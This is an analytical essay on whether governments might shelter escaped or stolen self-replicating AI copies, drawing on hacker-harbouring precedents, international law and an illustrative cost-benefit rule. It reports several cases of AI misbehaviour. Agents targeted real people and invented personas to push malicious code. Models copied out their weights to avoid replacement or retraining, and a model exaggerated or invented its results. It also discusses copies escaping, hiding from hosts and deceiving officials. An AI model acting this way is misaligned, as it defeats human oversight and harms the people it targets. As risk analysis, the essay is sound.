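The best-documented incident happened at the institute itself. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two simulated networks in July 2026, in which seven models attempted hacking challenges over 122 runs. The agents had access to the open internet, and the institute had turned off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

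The institute had given the agents internet access on purpose and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, so this was not an escape. But the behavior had begun three days before the alert. If an organization that specializes in testing AI can take three days to notice what its own agents are doing, a government may take much longer to notice a copy in a rented server room.

### Better at breaking in than at hiding

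AI models have become much better at breaking into networks since the spring. In April 2026, a model completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network for the first time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December, reports that two OpenAI models have taken over a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

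GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The model had some help, since OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security staff were watching, and a setup error gave it a head start.

The security company Irregular was more cautious about GPT-6 Astra. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious weaknesses but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Irregular and AISI may have different standards for a hardened network. The model also scored 52 percent on evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 percent. This result matters more here because an unauthorized copy would need to break in only occasionally, but would have to stay hidden all the time unless a government protected it.

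A forecast from March 2026 gave 2028 to 2030 as a guess for when AI agents could feasibly attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without constant supervision. The guess extended past trends, including a doubling of models' hacking abilities about every eight months. AISI has since reported that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every few months, and that the pace is increasing. Given this and the results above, the guess now looks too late for the hacking itself.

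But the forecast also assumed that such an agent could set up its own servers, pay for them, coordinate its copies and avoid shutdown. The newer results provide much less evidence about those abilities. The fastest attack on AISI's network lasted an afternoon, and nobody appears to have published a test in which an agent had to support itself for months.

### Nothing to arrest

Russian officials can threaten a hacker's freedom, family and property. The FSB reportedly recruited Dokuchaev by threatening to prosecute him, and a court took two BMWs from one of the REvil defendants. Yakubets had brought his father, brother and cousins into Evil Corp, so an official could have put pressure on him by threatening any of them.

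A host state can cut an AI copy's power, delete its weights or take its money. Any of these may stop the copy, but threatening to do them works only if the copy would change its behavior to avoid them, and the evidence that today's models would do so is mixed. Air and colleagues think current systems may have no lasting motive to replicate. They also cite the argument that training AI for longer tasks could produce something like a drive for self-preservation, because an agent gets more done if nobody switches it off.

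Some experiments suggest that threats could backfire. Air and colleagues cite one in which models that were told they would be replaced sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server. In another, Claude 3 Opus copied out its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials after training on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to obey harmful requests, compared with 0.5 percent without those documents. Researchers designed both experiments to provoke this behavior, so the results are a poor guide to how often it would happen elsewhere. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shanghai AI Laboratory has also begun testing self-replication under persistent threats of termination.

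If a real copy reacted this way, a host state that threatened it to make it obey might instead cause it to spread to another country. A Russian hacker who falls out with the FSB can flee too, but he may face arrest on an American warrant, while a copy that reaches a foreign server risks losing only that server.

These differences apply mainly to escaped, released or abandoned copies. If a copy was stolen, the state can threaten the thief as it would any other hacker, for as long as he can control the copy.

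### Giving up one copy of many

When Vasinskyi went to prison, REvil lost an affiliate, because no copy of him could carry on his work elsewhere. Stopping a self-replicating agent, by contrast, means disabling every copy, as Air and colleagues point out. Their chain left models in four countries in under three hours, and each had its own weights and could run without the others. Even if the Finnish government cooperated fully with a foreign request and shut down the copy in Finland, the other three would still be running.

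A government could also surrender a copy of an AI without losing anything. When Russia arrested the REvil suspects, it had to give up people, even if it could spare them. If it handed over a server or a disk with an AI's weights on it, it could still have the same files saved somewhere else. The Americans could see that Vasinskyi was in their courtroom, but they would have no comparable way to check that Russia had deleted every file.

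They would have to judge by whether the attacks stopped. That would be unfair to an honest host, because copies in other countries might continue the same attacks after it had deleted its own. A government that expects no credit for cooperating has less reason to cooperate.

An AI copy would be worth little in an exchange like the one that returned Vinnik to Russia. The United States could offer Vinnik because it was holding him and Russia wasn't, but a government wouldn't release a prisoner for a file it might be able to get elsewhere.

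The contrast is weaker for hacking businesses than for individual hackers. Aeza kept operating after its founders' arrest, and attacks kept rising after police seized LockBit's systems. Investigators might even learn more from a seized copy than from a prisoner, who can refuse to talk. In the July incident, one agent left accounts and files online that later agents found and reused. If a copy left similar traces, investigators could use them to look for the other copies.

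### The host can take the weights

FSB officers who wanted to use Alexsey Belan's skills had to keep him free and let him make money on the side, because those skills were in his head. Police who found a copy of an AI model could duplicate its weights, which hold most of its skills, then switch off the original and run the duplicate under their own instructions. The weights of the biggest Qwen model that Air and colleagues tested take up about 119 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

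A state could turn a tolerated AI copy into a state-run operation overnight. According to Recorded Future, Russia protects hackers who are useful to it. Usefulness would protect a running AI copy much less, because the state could keep the useful part of the copy and get rid of the rest.

The model might refuse to work for its new operators, but this would probably not stop them for long. Air and colleagues note that whoever holds a model's weights can remove its safety training by training it further. A model that consistently pursued a goal of its own might be harder to redirect, but the tests don't show whether it would be.

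A copy might also be able to hide its weights from the machine's owner. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) describes chips with isolated areas that can conceal both a program and its data, but adds that this protection has "important provisos". A government that had the machine in its own laboratory would also be an unusually strong opponent.

The copy's weights would often be of little value to the host government. All the models that copied their own weights in the May tests were free to download, so no government would need to shelter a copy to get them. The weights would matter most if an unreleased model had been stolen or had escaped. With a public model, the host would be more interested in what the copy had collected, such as passwords, stolen documents, and access to foreign networks. Much of that could be on the same disk as the weights, where the host could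 take it too.

### Large models need a host, small ones may not

A hacker can work from a laptop, but a large model needs specialized chips. The biggest Qwen model ran on two H100s, data-center chips that together cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent. Air and colleagues expect the most capable models to need substantially more. These machines are expensive, use a lot of power and are usually in data centers whose owners the authorities can identify, so the host state can find a large copy. Foreign governments can also try to limit the host's supply of chips, a form of pressure they can't use against a hacker.

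Small models weaken that hold. Qwen3.6-27B needed only one A100, an older chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, and Air and colleagues calculate that the model would fit on a high-end consumer graphics card. It also succeeded more often than a Qwen model more than four times its size.

Much smaller models may soon spread without any data center. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman warned that AI could be months away from copying itself across cheap devices such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. They got a model with nine billion parameters running on eight of the nine kinds of hardware they tried. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could already complete many of the steps of self-replication, but they made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expected small models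 to overcome this by about the end of the year if they kept improving at the usual rate. The copies might take days to double in number, but nobody could shut them all off from a central point.

This is a projection from simplified tests, but if it is right, such copies would hardly need a host state. They would be running in thousands of homes, and a government that received a complaint could truthfully answer that it was unable to remove them all, which is different from tolerating them.

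The two kinds of machine can also work together. In Guan and colleagues' worm, simple devices extended the program's reach but depended on machines with graphics chips to run the model. If police removed all of those machines, they would disable the rest, at least until the worm found another. A government could probably shelter the large copies most easily and would have the most reason to, but it would also find their presence the hardest to explain.

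### Would a copy spare victims at home?

Telling an AI copy to follow the no-attacks-at-home rule would be easy. In Air and colleagues' chain, each copy passed the original instructions on to the next, and those instructions could have included a line about protected countries. Hackers have already automated part of the rule, for example in the malicious program that shuts down when it finds a Russian keyboard setting.

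The copy might not obey its host. Before the July incident, AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed to be told. The agents therefore ignored an unstated limit, which is not as bad as breaking an explicit rule. AISI also could not be certain when the agent in the worst case understood that it was acting in the real world and not in a fictional test. This would matter to a host state too, because a model that believed its targets were part of an exercise might not spare those in the host country.

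Refusals in the May tests were unreliable. The biggest Qwen model refused in 62 percent of runs at the first stage of the chain, none at the second and 78 percent at the third. The targets and the wording of the instructions differed between stages, and the researchers found that wording could determine whether a model refused. A model might follow the rule under one set of instructions and ignore it under another.

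People break the rule too. The Nova gang reportedly apologized after its affiliate attacked Eriell Group, presumably because it had protection to lose. An AI copy has an equivalent reason to behave only if the prospect of shutdown influences what it does and it runs on machines the host controls. A copy of the same model in Brazil could attack a Russian bank from beyond the FSB's reach. The FSB could punish the copy in Moscow for the attack, but there is no reason to think that would affect the one in Brazil.

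The host state could also restrain the copy without threatening it. Officials could block the machine's connections to domestic addresses, monitor its traffic, or take the weights and train the model to avoid certain targets. These methods would probably work better than threats, though a capable agent might get around a blocked connection. They would also require officials to supervise the copy continuously, and a government that did so could no longer claim to be ignoring it.

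### What still carries over

A government could still deny protecting an AI copy, in some ways more easily than it can deny protecting hackers. The National Crime Agency could trace Evil Corp's protection to a member's father-in-law, who had a career in the FSB, but an escaped copy has no relatives and may never have dealt with an official. If it uses an open-weight model, the same weights may be running legally on thousands of other machines, so investigators would learn even less from identifying the model than they learned about the attack on CNA from the similarities between Evil Corp's programs. A government could also plausibly say that it hadn't noticed the copy, but only until another government sent it the server's address.

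An AI copy could be useful in the same ways as a hacker. A model that can take over a company's network in an afternoon for $50 could steal documents for an intelligence service or money for whoever controls it. But good hackers are scarce, while a state may not need to shelter a copy if it can rent or download a comparable model.

Both also need money. Allen and colleagues note that cryptocurrency lets users open accounts and transfer funds without identifying themselves. They warn that combining it with AI could create "unstoppable autonomous agents", but consider it an open question which of these threats are realistic. A copy could keep its savings in coins that no issuer can freeze. Renting servers from ordinary companies may be harder, since models in early tests had trouble passing the identity checks such companies use.

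A bulletproof hosting company might not ask for identification, but it still has to pay for electricity. It can transfer its internet addresses to another company, as Aeza did, but its machines stay where they are and keep using power. Its owners can go to prison even if their customer can't. A host state that could not threaten an AI copy could therefore put pressure on the company hosting it, though Aeza's servers kept running after two of its owners were arrested.

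## Why a government might shelter unauthorized AI copies

A government that found an unauthorized AI copy could often save whatever it wanted and switch off the machine. It would need a further reason to leave the copy running against the wishes of its developer and foreign police. Nobody has found a government doing this, so the possible reasons have to come from cases in which states protected hackers or terrorist groups.

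### Passive sponsors of terrorism

Few governments openly arm and train terrorists, but many have left them alone. In *Confronting Passive Sponsors of Terrorism*, Byman (2005) calls a government a passive sponsor if it knowingly lets a terrorist group raise money, recruit or take refuge on its territory but doesn't help it directly. The term covers governments that misjudge the danger or deliberately avoid building the police and intelligence services they would need to stop the group, but not governments that don't know about the group, try to stop it and fail, or are too weak to act.

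Byman compares four cases:

- Saudi Arabia looked the other way while people linked to al-Qaeda raised money there.
- Pakistan ignored the freedom that al-Qaeda enjoyed in neighboring Afghanistan, partly because the group helped Pakistan's allies there and in Kashmir.
- Greece made little effort to catch November 17, a small Marxist group that killed at least 23 people between 1975 and 2002.
- The United States let supporters of the Provisional IRA raise money and buy guns for its campaign against Britain, a close American ally. Until the late 1980s, perhaps 80 percent of the group's weapons came from the United States.

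He finds three reasons for this behavior, which often occur together. Many citizens sympathize with the group's cause, the group seems to pose little danger to the host, and inaction does the government little harm or even benefits it indirectly. Support shrank in all four cases, though least clearly in Pakistan. It shrank because allies applied pressure, public opinion changed or the group attacked its host.

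The last two reasons could easily apply to an AI copy that attacked only foreigners. Sympathy is less likely. Irish-Americans gave money because they cared about Northern Ireland, and a program that steals passwords has no comparable cause. A government would probably want larger benefits from a copy before it took the same risk. Byman chose four governments that tolerated terrorists, so his cases can't show how often governments with similar reasons refused.

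### Abilities the state cannot buy or build

State hackers already use foreign AI models. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group ran the campaign largely through Anthropic's own model, Claude. A handful of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

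The human operators chose the targets. They wrote a program that split each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless separately and gave the tasks to several instances of Claude. They also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defenses. Claude then mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. The operators approved the most important steps, such as moving from scouting to attack. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator spent two to ten minutes on the results. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

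If Anthropic identified the group correctly, the campaign is good evidence that a state will use another country's AI to spy. The company named no victims and did not explain why it blamed China. But the operators used accounts on Anthropic's service, not an unauthorized copy, and the company banned the accounts as it found them over ten days.

Those bans show what a state could gain from its own copy. A foreign developer could not cut off the state's access or monitor its use. Further training could remove the copy's safeguards, so that nobody would need to deceive it with a cover story.

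However, states and companies have found other ways to get these abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking espionage group that used Claude against more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group's AI agents checked whether security products recognized its malware and rebuilt it until it was no longer detected. The group did this through Anthropic's service, months after the publicity about the Chinese campaign.

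Chinese AI companies have gone further by copying Claude's abilities into their own models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. It says Alibaba used such material to train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of Qwen, the family of models that copied themselves in the May tests. Anthropic competes with these companies, and the evidence concerns companies, not governments. But if Anthropic is right, any government can download a model trained partly on Claude's answers without having to shelter an unauthorized copy.

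A state might still want a copy of a model that it could not get in these ways. Apart from one case of distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. The Chinese company Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, gave up because of the safeguards and turned to models it considered less well protected. An escaped or stolen copy of a model like Mythos would therefore be worth far more to a state than another copy of Qwen. But the state could take the weights and run the model itself, without sheltering the copy it had found.

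### Money

North Korea shows how much a state can earn from theft if it has little legal trade to lose. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that an AI let loose on the internet could steal cryptocurrency as North Korea does and spend it on more copies of itself in scattered data centers. In that scenario the AI keeps the money, so a host state would have to charge for protection to profit.

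The closest precedent for such a payment is the money al-Qaeda gave the Taliban while it was based in Afghanistan. Byman cites an estimate of $10 million to $20 million a year, perhaps two thirds of "the movement's budget". If that means the Taliban's budget, it is hard to reconcile with his statement that the Taliban may have collected $120 million from smuggling and drugs in 1995. The Taliban may therefore have depended on al-Qaeda's money less than the two-thirds estimate implies.

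The income, however important, was tiny compared with what the Taliban lost when the United States overthrew them within months of al-Qaeda's September 2001 attacks. A government that relies partly on income from the criminals it shelters has to worry that they will attack a victim strong enough to retaliate.

To be worth sheltering, an AI copy also has to offer a state more than its existing hackers do. North Korea's hackers hand over what they steal, while a copy that controlled its own savings might hand over only as much as it had to. North Korea could also give its hackers an open-weight model instead of sheltering a copy. The money from a copy would be more tempting to a poor government without a hacking service, or to a militia or local official who could keep it.

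### Operations the state can deny

Russia could deny ordering the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia because it mobilized hackers who were not on its payroll. An AI copy might make denial even easier, since it could attack a rival without a person giving the order. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, warns that AI could one day make some attacks very difficult to trace, or could spread false information about who was responsible.

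Smaller states might have a particular interest in sheltering unauthorized AI copies. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) argues that governments have reasons to build AI agents that can autonomously attack electricity, fuel and water supplies. Such an agent could threaten a stronger enemy. It could also serve as a "cyber dead hand", which would retaliate automatically if an attack killed the country's leaders or cut the country off from the internet. This would appeal to governments that can't afford nuclear weapons. In 2025 Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. They were discussing agents that states build, but a state that could not build one might see a capable unauthorized copy as a substitute.

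Using a sheltered AI as a dead hand conflicts with using it for deniable attacks. A dead hand deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, whereas a deniable attack requires the host to hide its connection with the AI. A government that announced it had such a weapon would find it harder to deny the next attack.

Deniability also reduces control, since officials might not be able to recall a copy that had spread abroad. Even a weapon under state control can do more damage than the state expected. NotPetya, a destructive program that Russia released in 2017, caused billions of dollars in losses around the world. No government treated it as a reason for war, which suggests that the penalty for a deniable attack can be small. A government that followed Healey in holding the host state responsible might respond more harshly.

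### Something to trade

Pakistan's cooperation after September 2001 shows how valuable a host's help can become. Pakistani officials worked with the Americans to arrest hundreds of people, including Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks. According to Byman, the United States pledged $3 billion in aid and waived many sanctions over Pakistan's nuclear program. Pakistan kept much of the network that supported militants in Kashmir.

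A government sheltering an AI copy could offer to shut it down, hand over its records or let the developer examine how it had escaped. In return, the government might ask for money, an end to sanctions or chips it could not otherwise import. Being paid to cooperate can also give a government a reason to leave the problem unsolved. An American intelligence official predicted that Pakistani forces would be "just a bit tardy" whenever they had a chance to catch a major figure. Byman attributes such half-measures to the Pakistani president's weakness at home and fear of provoking Islamist groups, so they do not show that he was trying to keep the payments coming.

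The aid alone might not have persuaded Pakistan, which was also responding to a threat. If it had refused, the United States might have sided permanently with India and damaged Pakistan's fragile economy.

An AI copy would usually be worth less in a trade than a wanted terrorist, because the buyer could not be sure that no other copies existed. By offering the copy, the government would also admit that it knew the copy existed. Bargaining value is therefore more likely to explain why a government keeps a copy it already has than why it accepts one.

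### Evidence kept from a rival

The IRA's supporters in the United States found new identities and jobs for its fugitives. This left British intelligence with fewer arrested members to question, which made it harder to learn about the group. One American judge refused to extradite a man who had killed a British soldier, on the grounds that the crime was political.

Police who seized an AI copy's server might find its instructions, the files it had stolen and the names of people who had paid it. If the host government's own intelligence service had used the copy, those records could expose the service. The developer would also want to know how the weights got out, and a rival government might prefer that the developer never found the security gap, in case another model could get out the same way.

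The American government does not seem to have protected IRA members to keep secrets from Britain, so the precedent shows the effect but not the motive. A government with something to hide would also do better to destroy the copy than to shelter it. It could wipe the disks, announce that it had dealt with the problem and perhaps get some credit. Wanting to hide evidence can explain why a government refuses to hand over a server, but not why it would keep the server running.

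### Shelter without a decision

A copy might survive in a country because its leaders did not know about it, even if they had never weighed any of these benefits. Byman does not blame Indonesia for al-Qaeda's activities there before 2001, because its government was unaware of them. By the same reasoning, a government that had not found a copy would not be to blame for harboring it.

A government may also know and be unable to act. Byman cites Somalia and Tajikistan, which were both far too weak to confront al-Qaeda. But Greece shows that weakness can be partly a choice. After the military dictatorship ended in 1974, many Greeks feared strong security services more than they feared terrorists, and politicians kept the services divided and ineffective. For almost three decades the police caught no members of the terrorist group November 17. Foreign pressure grew as the 2004 Olympics approached,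 and after a bomber bungled an attack in 2002, the police arrested most of the group. A government could likewise leave itself unable to find AI copies by never training anyone to look for them, and then truthfully say it had found none.

Bribery could protect an AI copy even where the state was strong enough to shut it down. Some Russian investigators have taken millions from criminals. An official who took cryptocurrency from a hosting company would not need to know that one of the company's customers was an AI. The copy might never offer a bribe, because the company would have its own reasons to pay officials to leave it alone.

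The law might also protect a copy. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) asks who should own an AI that nobody can trace to an owner. If it runs on a server that one person or company uses exclusively, he would make them the owner. If it runs in a large commercial cloud, he would generally give ownership to whoever first gained access and took custody, and offer a bounty if capturing the AI cost more than it was worth.

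Fagan's rule is meant to bring stray AI back under somebody's control and make its earnings taxable. A government could misuse the rule by declaring a valuable copy ownerless and claiming it. But if the developer could show that it owned the weights, the AI would be traceable and the rule would not apply.

A country might instead recognize some AI systems as persons. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that they would then have rights, though the state would still have to protect people from them. It compares switching an AI off to a longer version of the tiny pauses between a computer's operations. On that view, a court could stop a copy without destroying it. Stopping the copy might satisfy its victims but not a developer who wanted the weights deleted.

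No such recognition appears close. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) surveys existing rules and finds that they almost universally treat AI systems as objects. When an AI system causes harm, even by going rogue, the legal question is which person or company is responsible.

### A simple rule

The strategic reasons can be combined in a rule. A government shelters a copy if

s + r + v > a × p + q × h + k

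The left side is the sum of the yearly benefits. Deniable operations and hidden evidence count as services, so they are included in s. The right side is the sum of the expected yearly costs. Each possible cost is multiplied by its probability, so a 10 percent chance of losing $2 billion counts as $200 million. The figures below are invented to illustrate the rule and are in millions of dollars a year.

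| Term | Isolated state | Trade-dependent state | Major power |
|---|---|---|---|
| s, value of the copy's services | 200 | 50 | 20 |
| r, revenue for the host | 600 | 300 | 0 |
| v, bargaining value | 50 | 20 | 100 |
| **Total benefits** | **850** | **370** | **120** |
| a, chance that foreigners identify the host | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| p, cost of foreign pressure if they do | 100 | 1,500 | 500 |
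| q, chance of serious harm at home | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| h, cost of that harm | 2,000 | 500 | 5,000 |
| k, cost of hosting and control | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| **Expected costs** | **380** | **1,300** | **850** |
| Decision | Shelter | Refuse | Refuse |

For the isolated state, the expected harm from foreign pressure is 0.8 × 100, or 80, and the expected harm at home is 0.1 × 2,000, or 200. Hosting adds 100, bringing the total to 380. This is well below the benefits of 850, so the state shelters the copy.

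Foreign governments would find it hard to change that decision with sanctions, because they would have to raise p from 100 to almost 700. That may be impossible if the state has little trade left. A greater danger at home would change the decision more easily. The state would refuse if q rose from 0.1 to about a third. At q = 0.4, for example, the expected costs would be 80 + 800 + 100 = 980.

The trade-dependent state refuses to shelter the copy because it would lose so much business if foreigners found out. If the chance of identification fell from 80 percent to below 18 percent, with everything else the same, the state would shelter it. The ability to trace a copy therefore matters most for governments that would lose the most by being caught.

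A major power has little use for an ordinary copy because it has good models of its own. The benefits of keeping one are 120 and the costs are 850. If the copy were a rival's much better model, the benefit s might be 2,000 instead of 20. The total benefits would then be 2,100, and the state would keep it.

That last result may not hold, because the state could also save the weights and shut down the copy it had found. If this preserved 1,900 of the 2,000 in services, leaving the copy running would add only 100. With the bargaining value, the benefits of sheltering it would total 200, and the state would refuse. For the rule to work, s should include only what the state would lose by saving the weights and shutting down the copy.

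The figures are invented, so they can't show which countries are dangerous, but the pattern fits some of the historical record. Russia jailed Lurk's leader but left alone many hackers who stole only from foreigners. Saudi Arabia acted cautiously against al-Qaeda's supporters under American pressure after 2001, and much more firmly after the group attacked targets inside the kingdom in May 2003. In both countries, harm at home seems to have strongly influenced whether the government acted firmly.

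### What the rule leaves out

The rule leaves out Byman's first reason, public sympathy, because it includes what a government loses by sheltering a copy but not the political risk of shutting it down. Pakistan's president risked his hold on power when he moved against al-Qaeda, and Greek politicians who supported tougher terrorism laws met fierce opposition. Voters might defend an AI copy that ran a popular service or that many people regarded as a person, though few would defend one that robbed hospitals.

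The rule also assumes that a government makes one decision for the whole country. In practice, the people who profit from a copy may not bear its full cost. Suppose that intelligence officers in the trade-dependent state get the services and revenue, worth 350, and pay only the hosting cost of 50. They gain 300 by protecting the copy, so they will keep it unless somebody above them intervenes, even though the country as a whole loses 930.

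Pakistan was similarly divided. Al-Qaeda had sympathizers in the army, and the police found Khalid Sheikh Mohammed in Rawalpindi, where the army has its headquarters. This does not prove that senior officers were hiding him, but it does mean that a promise from the president was not enough to show what every part of his government would do.

Governments can also misjudge the risk. According to Byman, the Saudi royal family had known since the early 1990s that al-Qaeda was violently opposed to it, yet until 2003 it appears to have treated the group as a nuisance it could divert elsewhere. If officials in the isolated state believed that q was 0.1 when it was really 0.4, they would expect to gain 470 a year but would lose 130. They might not discover the mistake until the copy had done serious damage.

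An authoritarian government might make this mistake about AI in particular, because it is used to controlling people through fear. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make such governments less secure, because an agent might break the law or undermine the regime despite early efforts to train it to share the regime's values. This is a prediction, and it may go too far in calling efforts to motivate such agents futile, since training does change how models behave. Still, a ruler who thought a copy could help overthrow him might refuse it even if the average result looked profitable. The rule doesn't account for this, because it counts a small chance of losing power like any other expense.

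An AI copy could also distort the information officials use to decide whether to shelter it. Hackers exaggerate their usefulness and hide their other business too, but officials can question them, watch their families and compare them with people they have dealt with before. Officials would have less experience with an AI. A copy might invent successes, falsely promise to spare domestic targets or conceal that it had spread to other machines.

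Even a model that is not trying to win protection can mislead its operators. In the 2025 spying campaign, Anthropic found that Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check everything. A government that judged a copy's value from the copy's own reports could easily set s too high.

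Bargaining would make the problem harder. If the host threatened to shut a copy down, the copy could offer more money or warn that copies elsewhere would retaliate. Generous and colleagues doubt that the United States could deter a powerful rogue AI, and a host state might also be unable to.

### Scenarios of rogue AI and states

Some writers have speculated about how a relationship between a government and a rogue AI might begin. They describe systems more capable than any copy known to exist, and they disagree about whether an AI would need a state at all.

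The March 2026 forecast of autonomous hacking agents describes weak states as the easiest hosts. Scam compounds in Myanmar already pay militias allied with the ruling junta to be left alone, and the forecast suggests AI agents could make similar deals with militias and corrupt officials. An agent might eventually gain enough influence to become a kind of "digital warlord". Stronger states could offer more, including military protection, but the forecast predicts that most would consider the arrangement too risky, with North Korea the main exception.

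The forecast also requires an AI with great skill at negotiation, which is different from skill at hacking. The AI might have to pretend to be a group of human criminals, or recruit some, because officials would be very wary of dealing openly with an autonomous AI. It would also have to stop its host from copying it or taking control. A model that could do all this would be much more dangerous than a hacker looking for a safe place to work, so a sensible government would have more reason to refuse it. However, the weak states that the forecast is concerned with may not be able to tell such a model from an ordinary hacker.

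States play several other roles in fictional scenarios. In one, an AI gives itself to foreign spies, escapes onto the internet and later stirs up conflict between the United States and China. In another, an AI contacts the American president with demands within days of escaping. In a third, some governments fight an attempt to shut down much of the internet to stop a rogue AI, calling the shutdown a Western provocation and an act of war.

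In the last scenario, governments protect an AI by accident, without any deal, because they distrust the people asking them to turn off their networks. Something milder has already happened with hackers. After the ransomware talks ended, Moscow complained that it lacked evidence against REvil. A state that received an urgent American request to shut down a data center might suspect a trick, especially if it could not examine the evidence itself. It could then leave a copy of the AI running for months without wanting anything from it.

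## What the law asks of a host state, and what others can do if it refuses

A government may have a legal duty to investigate a rival's request to shut down a copy of an AI, even if it suspects the request is a trick. The duty comes from a case about naval mines. States disagree about whether it extends to computers, and no international court appears to have applied it to an AI.

### The duty to stop known harm

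In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had warned nobody. The judges cited every state's obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights. The judgment is the best-known source of the duty of due diligence.

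Lawyers usually apply the duty under three conditions:

- The host state knows about the activity. Britain had no direct proof that Albania knew, but the court accepted circumstantial evidence, since foreigners can't investigate freely on another state's territory. It relied partly on the close watch that Albania kept on the channel.
- The host state can do something about it. Albania could have warned the ships. The duty requires reasonable efforts, and a state that tries and fails has not broken it.
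- The harm to other states is serious.

A large AI copy in a data center could easily meet all three conditions once a foreign government had sent the host state the server's address and evidence of attacks. Before then, it would be harder to prove that the host knew, because no government watches every rented server as Albania watched its coast. Copies spread over thousands of household devices might fail the second condition. A copy that only did legal work for money would fail the third, even if its developer wanted it back.

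In 2015 a UN group of experts that included Americans, Russians and Chinese agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts against computers. Germany, France, Japan and the African Union consider due diligence binding in cyberspace. The United States, Britain and Israel have said there is too little state practice to establish such a rule there, and New Zealand said in 2020 that it was not yet convinced.

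Britain won the Corfu Channel case but doubts that the rule from it covers servers. The United States has complained more than anyone about Russian gangs, but has avoided claiming that tolerating them breaks a general legal duty. One likely reason is that hackers also rent servers from American and British companies, and a binding rule would let other governments complain about that.

### When a copy's acts become the state's own

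Due diligence makes a state responsible for its own failure to act. Responsibility for the attack itself is more serious, and a UN commission of lawyers set out the usual tests for it in 2001. A private group's conduct becomes the state's if the group acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the government later acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own.

A tolerated copy that nobody directs fails the first test. The host may supply its electricity and be able to cut it off, but the International Court of Justice has required much more. In 1986 it found that the United States had armed, trained and financed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it did not treat their abuses as American acts because there was no proof that Washington controlled the operations in which they occurred. The test also covers only "a person or group of persons", which a program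 is not. If officials gave the copy instructions, lawyers could probably treat it as the state's equipment and hold the state responsible for what its officials did with it.

A state can become responsible for private acts by adopting them, as Iran did when militants held Americans hostage. When the militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, Iran was at first responsible only for failing to protect it. Ayatollah Khomeini then endorsed the occupation and the government kept it going, so the International Court of Justice treated the militants as agents of the state from that point on.

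A government that publicly defended an AI copy's attacks and refused to stop them could meet this test. One that said nothing while it collected the stolen documents probably would not, because benefiting from an act is different from acknowledging it. A host state therefore has another reason to deny everything. If it also rejects due diligence, it can argue that it has broken no general rule.

### The UN Cybercrime Convention

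A treaty could settle what the law requires of the states that join it. The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, after Russia had pushed for such a treaty for years. About 70 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, including Russia and China but not the United States. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, and in early 2026 it was still far short of forty.

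Members of the treaty must criminalize hacking, computer fraud and laundering the proceeds. They must also keep a contact point available at all hours, preserve data quickly when another member asks, and help each other search computers and seize evidence. If a member won't extradite a suspect because he is its citizen, it must refer the case to its own prosecutors. That duty is meant for cases like Evil Corp and Conti, whose leaders Russia neither extradited nor tried. Prosecutors could still decide they lacked evidence, which is what Russian officials said about REvil.

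A member can refuse to help for several reasons:

- It believes that helping would harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests.
- The conduct is not a crime under its own law.
- It has good reason to think that the other state wants to punish someone for his political opinions, religion, nationality or similar reasons.

The first ground is the widest, because the host state decides for itself what its interests are. The state has to give reasons, but an intelligence service that wanted to keep a copy of the AI running could simply cite national security.

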